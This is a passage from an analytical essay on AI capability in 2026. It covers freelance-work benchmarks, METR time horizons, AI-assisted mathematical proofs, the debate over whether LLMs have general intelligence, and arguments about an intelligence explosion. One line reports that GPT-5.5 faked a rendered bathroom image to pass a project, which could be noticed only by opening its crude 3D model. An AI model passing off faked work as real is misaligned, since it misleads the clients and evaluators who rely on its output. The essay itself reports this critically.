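| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
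| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best agent went from completing 6 acceptable projects to about 99 in a little over a year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports much lower scores for the next-best models, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early improvement came from a better set-up for the agents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents tested in July had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. GPT-5.5, one of the three models tested this way, scored only 6.3%, so the set-up alone does not explain Fable 5's score.

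Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree on 94% of it. Agreement is a better test of the judges now that four projects in ten pass, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the AI's work became more complex. AI can't yet replace the human judges. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which could only be noticed by opening the crude 3D model behind it.

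People score 100% by definition, because each project is judged against the work of the professional who completed it. But no one freelancer designs rings, mixes audio and draws floor plans. One person who attempted all 240 projects might well score below 41.3%, so Fable 5.2 falls short of the specialists as a group but may have a wider range than any one of them.

The results also depend on whether one counts projects or their dollar value. In 2025 Grok 4 completed five projects worth a total of $858, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180. Dollar value is arguably the better measure of "economically valuable work". Manus's six projects were 2.5% of the total number but only 1.2% of the total value.

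The projects leave out physical work, teamwork and work that requires talking to the client. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report, therefore warns that a score of 41% on these projects does not mean AI can do 41% of all remote work. It also quotes the Center for AI Safety's estimate that the score doubles every three months. That pace must end soon, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

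### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. Skilled people first do the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, as emptysqua.re explains. (If one person needs an hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours.) AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

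P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 40 hours and b = 1, a system would succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the system may finish much sooner.

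GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The main figures, as given in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

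The full title of METR's report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In September, Ballerano's *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (2026) explained that METR's tests gave no reliable figures above 16 hours because the best models passed nearly all the long tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but paying experts to spend weeks on them is expensive. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

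A model with a time horizon of a week may still be unable to replace an employee for a week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the same update that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Such data have their own selection problem, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI, but they are more relevant to what most employers would want to know.

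The method fails altogether on the RLI, where the Center for AI Safety found that projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. In July, models still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a task takes people seems to be a fair guide to its difficulty for AI in software, but a bad one across the wider range of remote work.

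### The Riemann hypothesis and other results in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Those zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the best-known estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

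The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used a computer to confirm both results and a 76,000-line version of the proof posted five days after the first.

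Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guide. It does not show whether Claude would have proved it from a one-line request, or with a guide who knew less mathematics.

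OpenAI's results from October are better evidence about systems working alone. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%) in 722 manuscripts, three of which OpenAI withdrew the next day because of a sign error. Knowing how many problems the model attempted is useful because a single famous success doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

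Other results from 2026 come from several branches of mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be matched to a four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

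This is breadth within mathematics, and it may extend a little further. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relays Anthropic's announcement that the model also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But proving a theorem, however hard, is a single task in Majumdar's mix. Mathematics is also easier to train for than most work because a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. This is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction or calming an angry customer.

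Models of the same family as Claude also write software and complete freelance projects, and this, rather than the proof, shows that Claude is clearly more general than Deep Blue. The 240 RLI projects are better evidence of how general Claude is than the most famous theorem of the century, even though many of the results were mediocre.

### Why work scores and ability scores disagree

GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and completed 1.7% of the RLI projects. One reason for the gap is that a system earns credit for each part of an ability test, while a client pays only for the whole project. Suppose that a project takes 20 independent steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets 83% of steps right would do well on a test of single steps but complete only about 2.5% of projects. One that gets 95.7% right would complete about 41%. So the sixteenfold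 rise on the RLI could come from a much smaller rise in reliability on each step.

The tools an AI system uses can widen or narrow the gap. GPT-5 completed twice as many projects using typed commands as it did using a screen and mouse, although its abilities were the same. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their own visual work, which fits GPT-5's low score for visual processing.

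A system's speed and low cost can raise its work score above what its abilities would suggest. An agent that makes many mistakes can still deliver good work if it criticises and redoes every draft. Fable 5's budget of $150 was below the median price of a project, so this method could also be economical, whereas a human freelancer who needed as many attempts would lose money.

The RLI also omits part of the worker's job. Real clients often do not know what they want, but the professional who completed each RLI project supplied its brief, so the instructions contain what the agent needs. Because every project is self-contained, GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage hardly mattered.

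Tests of work can give different results if they use different tasks. When the best agent completed 2.5% of the RLI projects, models were already close to professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's test of shorter tasks from 44 occupations. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he uses a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, which he admits leaves out most actual jobs. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on the group's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

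## The argument that AI already has human-level intelligence

In a *Nature* commentary of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs already have general intelligence. Epoch found that no model worked as well as one of its employees, but Chen and colleagues would not count this against AI. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, they think industry leaders distort the question by demanding profit, perfect reliability or instant learning, which general intelligence may produce but nobody requires of an individual person.

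Others had made the claim before. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Microsoft researchers saw "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4 in 2023. Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, declared in an essay that AGI was already here. Chen and colleagues give an explicit argument for the claim and answer ten objections.

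### The steps of the argument

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman performance.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads first.
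4. What LLMs now do is at least as broad and impressive as what leads us to credit people with general intelligence.
5. Holding machines to a different standard would be a bias, so LLMs have general intelligence too.

LeCun rejects the first step because he denies that human intelligence is general. Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They think the mathematician Alan Turing would have accepted the first step. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts this, noting that Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can think and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title. But rejecting the first step does little to weaken the argument, because Chen and colleagues conclude only that LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

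The second step is more important. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in them. Chen and colleagues give no exact threshold, relying instead on clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They don't require a machine to do everything, because no person can. For example, we don't consider humans less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

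How much is "enough" is therefore a matter of judgement. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* thinks the standard is too low, because an LLM has far more data, memory and energy than any person (in Majumdar's terms, a different budget). The commenter compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight.

### Three tiers of evidence and the Turing test

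Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at mathematical olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February they argued that the leading models had met the first two. They also mention AI-generated scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed, and AI-written literary texts that readers preferred to texts by human experts.

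Their evidence for the first tier is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first appeared in March 2025. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the commentary.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the person, so a program indistinguishable from a person would be chosen half of the time.

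The main study had 284 participants, some students and some recruited online, and 1,023 games. In some games, Jones and Bergen instructed the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In others, they instructed it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information, but no persona. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak program. They later repeated the test with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

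| Program | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

A program can beat real people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, matched their idea of a person better than most of its human opponents did. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done equally well if given the same instructions.

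These results are poor evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same mathematical ability without the persona, yet its win rate halved. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA but did no better. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Benjamin Bergen as saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

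Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro object that programs can pass Turing tests by exploiting gullible judges. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the wins, because the program has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Their study supports the first tier, which requires only adequate conversation, but the rest of the argument depends on the expert tier.

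Since February, mathematics has provided some evidence for the superhuman tier. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with an expert's guidance, and hardly any living mathematician has done anything comparable. If solving a problem that had been open since 1859 is enough, AI has reached this tier in mathematics. But a revolutionary breakthrough might also change which questions people ask, rather than only answer an existing one. The mathematical results also don't show that AI can make such breakthroughs in biology or chemistry. Chen and colleagues don't need the superhuman tier for their conclusion, since they deny that general intelligence requires superhuman performance.

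### Whether performance is evidence of intelligence

Many critics accept that LLMs perform well but deny that intelligence is the best explanation. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that an LLM that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. Engineers designed LLMs to produce the kind of language that people take as a sign of thought, so Salvaggio considers it circular to use that language as a test of thought. This is a good objection to the Turing test, but it is weaker where success doesn't depend on impressing anyone. Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The objection is also weaker for proofs that a computer can check.

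Besides the look-up table objection, Maudlin makes a related one at Daily Nous. He argues that taking into account whether an answer came from an unaided human is not a bias, because it is relevant evidence. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is enough unless we know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

Probability theory supports Maudlin, but also shows when the objection matters less. The odds that a system has general ability, after it succeeds at a task, are

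odds after = odds before × P(success if it has general ability) / P(success if it only imitates)

Suppose a system is equally likely to have general ability or to be an imitator. If a system with general ability would pass a familiar exam 95% of the time and an imitator 90%, a pass raises the probability of general ability only from 50% to 51%. If their chances of solving a new and difficult problem were 50% and 1%, success would raise the probability from 50% to 98%. These numbers are invented, but they show why solving one problem that nobody had solved before can be better evidence than passing many exams. Showing general ability still requires successes in different fields, since an excellent mathematician need not be good at anything else.

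*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature* replying to the commentary, objects that only the human mind is a black box. Vannacci argues that we are entitled to infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation for their cognitive behaviour. For LLMs, Vannacci thinks we already have a sufficient explanation, since engineers built them to predict the next token by statistical optimisation. Vannacci's longer essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, adds that a system can be complex without being mysterious.

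However, knowing how a network was trained does not tell us what it learned, just as knowing that natural selection shaped the brain does not explain how someone solves an equation. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. Even a full account of the mechanism would not rule out intelligence, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle but asks for behaviour that the known mechanism alone cannot explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism produces everything it does.

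Marcus and his co-authors argue more generally that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. This is correct, but Chen and colleagues base their argument on success in many areas, which the pigeons did not have. A short version of the criticism appeared in *Nature* as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*.

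### Recombined text and world models

Critics have called LLMs "stochastic parrots" since a 2021 paper of that name, which described language models as "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms without reference to meaning (quoted in segyges, *Polly Wants a Better Argument*). According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Chen and colleagues answer that models can solve new, unpublished mathematical problems, so they must do more than repeat their training data.

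In February critics could reply that these successes were modest. Marcus and his co-authors argued that solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems came from rapidly combining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. On Leiter Reports, one commenter quoted a paper whose authors thought the right expert could easily have solved the problems their AI had solved. Another argued that LLMs can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them, and so saw no reason to expect original proofs from them.

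The prediction about proofs turned out to be wrong within the year. The distinction behind it is also hard to apply because, as a third commenter pointed out, data for these models has so many dimensions that almost any new input counts as extrapolation. AI proofs may still be combinations of known techniques, but so are most human proofs.

The parrot objection also claims that a system trained only on text cannot connect words to the things they refer to. This is a claim about meaning, so mathematical results cannot refute it. segyges replies that every major model since GPT-4 has also trained on other material, including images. The premise of learning from text alone therefore no longer applies to these models, but philosophers can still disagree about whether training on images is enough for understanding.

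Other critics say LLMs have no world model. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An LLM can explain, for example, that a glass is more likely to break if it falls on stone than on a cushion. The philosopher Ali Hasan notes at Daily Nous that this reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are correct, including those about falling glasses, but the person doesn't understand them. A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of person and rulebook understands Chinese. Philosophers have debated this since 1980, and better test scores are unlikely to settle it.

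LeCun's version of the objection is easier to test. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, LeCun said that LLMs have succeeded because "language is easy" and that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. By this standard, answering questions about glasses is not enough. The experiment in which GPT-4 wrote about moving cautiously and then entered the robot's arena recklessly shows that a model can handle language well without being able to predict the consequences of its actions. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and researchers would have to repeat the test to find out whether current models have the same problem.

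### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that Hawking did have a body and acted on his own initiative. He thinks the serious version of the objection is that general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings.

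Hawking is also a weak example because he grew up able to move normally and became ill only as a young man. His case shows that someone can keep their intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a mind can develop without a body. LLMs are the best evidence so far that a great deal of ability can develop without one. Whether a mind can develop this way is a factual question, but whether general intelligence should include physical skills, such as loading a dishwasher, depends on the definition.

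Chen and colleagues conceded in February that LLMs do not form independent goals, and that even agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but speaks only when asked, and argue that such a system would be intelligent. Conner replies that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues assume the opposite in their Oracle example without arguing for it.

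Marcus and his co-authors include autonomous goal-directed behaviour in what they call the original standard for AGI. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an early statement of that standard, but Legg and Hutter's agent only pursues the rewards it is offered and doesn't choose its goal. Similarly, current agents can break an assigned software project into smaller tasks, choosing many intermediate goals but not the final one. The dispute is over whether general intelligence requires choosing the final goal too.

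### Inefficient learning and confident errors

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs need too much data by arguing that slow learning does not make the resulting skill any worse. Their example is a chess master who took ten years to reach that level. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies at Daily Nous that the difference between a child and an LLM is far larger than the difference between two chess players. She thinks the most likely explanation is that a baby recognises patterns, while an LLM relies on sheer volume of data.

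LLMs still need an enormous amount of training, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game in few moves. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Chollet would count the amount of training against the model's intelligence.

LLMs also hallucinate, meaning they confidently make false statements. Chen and colleagues respond that this is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, which they often assert confidently. Freschi objects that LLMs make a different kind of mistake than people do. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say where their own knowledge is weak, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable.

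Marcus and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings, a difference that can't be seen from the final ratings alone.

Chen and colleagues are right that a system can make some errors and still have general intelligence, since everyone makes errors. The critics' better objection is about whether a system can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Testers can measure this by checking whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. The objection would be much weaker if models did as well as people on such tests. If they did worse, that would show a real gap in metacognition.

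### Jagged intelligence and what the question is about

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that test results support such broad conclusions. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that people who have one skill often have similar ones, but that this pattern doesn't hold for AI. One of her examples is a math problem about the total number of kiwis Oliver picks. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, and the kiwis' size is irrelevant. Apple researchers found that adding irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

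The best models have since become less fragile, as their results on *Humanity's First Exam* show. Mitchell's criticism of the tests has held up better. She too doubts that an exam designed for people predicts an LLM's other abilities. This doubt weakens the fourth step of the argument, because much of the evidence for the expert tier comes from exams and competitions.

Mitchell also infers from AI's strange errors that any world models it has are "not like ours". Chen and colleagues could accept this, since they call machine intelligence alien and deny that general intelligence has to be humanlike. The remaining disagreement is whether abilities that vary so unpredictably are broad enough to count as general.

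Some scholars whom Mitchell discusses see an LLM as a technology that gives people access to what others have written, like a library or the printing press, rather than as an individual mind. A commenter on Leiter Reports similarly asks what people mean by "it" when they ask whether it is intelligent. They could mean GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or all the computation that such models perform. Testers can partly solve this problem by specifying the model, its tools and its memory. The library comparison also fits current agents less well than it fitted early chatbots, because agents can spend hours writing and testing a program.

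*Turing cycles* objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests science-fiction robots and that many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence". Readers may therefore think their conclusion is much stronger than it is. The essay also warns against treating intelligence as one thing, a mistake it finds in the history of intelligence testing. If human-level intelligence is a collection of different abilities, asking whether AI has it is like asking whether one toolbox is as good as another without saying what needs fixing. This is as much a problem for people who answer no as for those who answer yes.

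### Hassabis at Davos

Demis Hassabis is the clearest example of the disagreement about standards. He believes that humans have general intelligence and leads a company that builds some of the best LLMs, but at Davos, less than two weeks before the commentary appeared, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Kahn reports that Hassabis put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50% and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at the same meeting that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years.

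Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Chen and colleagues require only the cognitive breadth and depth of an individual person, so they and Hassabis could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

Hassabis also listed specific gaps, which are matters of fact. He said AI needed to learn from a few examples, keep learning over time, and get better at remembering, reasoning and planning. He added that it would have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which he called much harder than proving existing ones. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics suggest that the gaps in learning from a few examples and in reasoning have narrowed considerably since January. Resolving the Riemann hypothesis does not count as coming up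 with a new conjecture, because Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

More evidence could also settle whether models can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong, whether their predictions guide their actions, and how well exam scores predict their other abilities. Whether general intelligence requires choosing one's own goals, having physical skills or matching the best of humanity depends on how the term is defined, so more evidence could not settle it. The question of whether correct answers are enough for understanding is harder to classify. Maudlin and Vannacci treat it as a factual question about what happens inside the machine, but neither describes an experiment that would show a machine understands.

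## Whether claims about superintelligence are speculation

Nobody has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would have to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Critics often call predictions about one speculation, which can mean any of four things:

- The concept is incoherent, so there is nothing to predict.
- Nobody could test the prediction, because its defenders could explain away any result.
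- Nobody has tested it so far, although someone could.
- It is improbable on the evidence we have.

A good answer to one of these charges may not answer another. For example, showing that the concept makes sense doesn't make superintelligence any likelier. It also matters which claim the critics have in mind. The claim that machines could in principle far exceed people is modest compared with the claim that AI will quickly do so by improving itself.

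### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the bolder claim in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument explicit premises, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed its consequences for human control. In outline, the argument has four steps:

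1. AI becomes at least as good as people at designing AI.
2. Each generation of AI builds a better one.
3. Further improvements don't become too hard to find before AI is far beyond human level.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world.

For Chalmers, a superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that whether people can build AI more intelligent than themselves depends on the method they use. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the process to produce geniuses. Similarly, making a software copy of a brain more accurate does not make it cleverer than the original. But developers who reach human level with a learning algorithm can keep improving the algorithm and the training. Progress would stop there only if people happened to be about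 as intelligent as anything can be, or if human level happened to be the most that people can build. Chalmers finds neither possibility very plausible.

### Whether an explosion needs a single scale

A graph of an intelligence explosion has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without a way to rank intelligences, there is nothing to plot on the second axis. They think any such ranking would be arbitrary, so their view supports the charge that the concept is incoherent.

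Chalmers had noticed a related problem, that the choice of measure can determine whether intelligence appears to explode. Suppose successive systems score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some measure of intelligence, which looks like an explosion. If the measure is instead the number of doublings, the same systems score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady progress. Chalmers would allow only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but critics of the single scale distrust those judgements.

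Chalmers has a better reply, which does without intelligence altogether. It needs only two abilities, G and H:

- G amplifies itself. Systems with more of G are better at creating systems with more of G, by at least a proportionate amount.
- People can create systems that have more of G than people do.
- H is an ability we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

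If all three conditions hold and nothing intervenes, G will grow explosively and H will grow with it. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. The conditions need to hold for only one type of system, provided its successors are of the same type. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) accepts this reply and calls the dispute over a general factor a red herring here.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but it also weakens the conclusion. An explosion in programming ability leads to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only if nearly every other ability rises with it. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise this way than the ability to be happy, and he warns that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. The strong correlations between language models' benchmark scores are some evidence that their abilities would rise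 together, but developers have been trying to raise all those scores at once. AI systems that worked only on becoming better programmers might end up with far more uneven abilities.

### LeCun's house cat and the design of AI

LeCun's best-known objection is to the idea that AI could soon take over its own design. In 2024 a researcher who was leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes LeCun's reply that this was premature when nobody had even "a hint of a design" for anything cleverer than a house cat. He thought AI as capable as a person could easily be decades away.

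Under Chalmers's argument, a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process of self-improvement, as long as it was good enough at designing other systems. LeCun's remark assumes that AI has to match a cat first. But a program can write and test training code without a cat's physical skills. His objection works only if designing better AI depends on abilities that cats have and language models lack. It might, if the next advance requires the kind of world model LeCun is trying to build, but someone would have to show that.

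There is now evidence about AI's part in building AI, though most of it comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The engineers used to copy short snippets from a chatbot, but now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic adds that recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successor without people, is not yet possible and not inevitable.

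Producing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean doing eight times as much research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, while thinking, meetings and waiting for results took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the pace would only double. Another possible reason came up in the discussion of a post about the figure by Thomas Kwa, whose conclusions others at METR dispute. When code is easy to produce, a team can try more ideas, but it doesn't get better at coming up with good ones.

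People still make the main contributions to AI development. In a November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei repeated on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but said it might be able to soon.

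### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

In a 2017 essay, Chollet disputed the idea that one mind could build a better one. He argued that intelligence is tied to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus would not do well, and a better brain in an ordinary human life would be limited by that life. No individual has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. In Chollet's view, inventions come from civilisation as a whole, which accumulates knowledge and tools over generations, so we should not expect a single clever machine to match what billions of people do together.

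Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, takes a similar view of intelligence. On this view, calling a system intelligent means judging how it handles particular situations, and the system has no separate capacity that it carries from one situation to the next.

Both views are strong objections to the idea of a lone program that becomes godlike by rewriting itself in isolation, but they are weaker against what AI companies are doing. An agent at Anthropic works with other agents and human colleagues, and it draws on decades of published research and many chips, so it is already part of the civilisation that Chollet describes. An intelligence that was useful only in an AI laboratory could still speed up that laboratory's work. The self-improvement loop would then involve the whole organisation. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a model that does much of the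 coding and experiments speeds up development of the next model, which then takes over still more of the work.

### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on implausible assumptions about how fast improvement can continue. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

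Chalmers considered this the most promising objection. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If each generation instead gained the full 10%, AI would be a hundred times more intelligent after 49 generations, assuming that intelligence can be meaningfully compared in this way.

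A simple model shows where the line falls between fizzling out and exploding. Suppose that research speeds up in proportion to AI's ability, and that each doubling of ability takes k times as much research as the one before. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × k / 2

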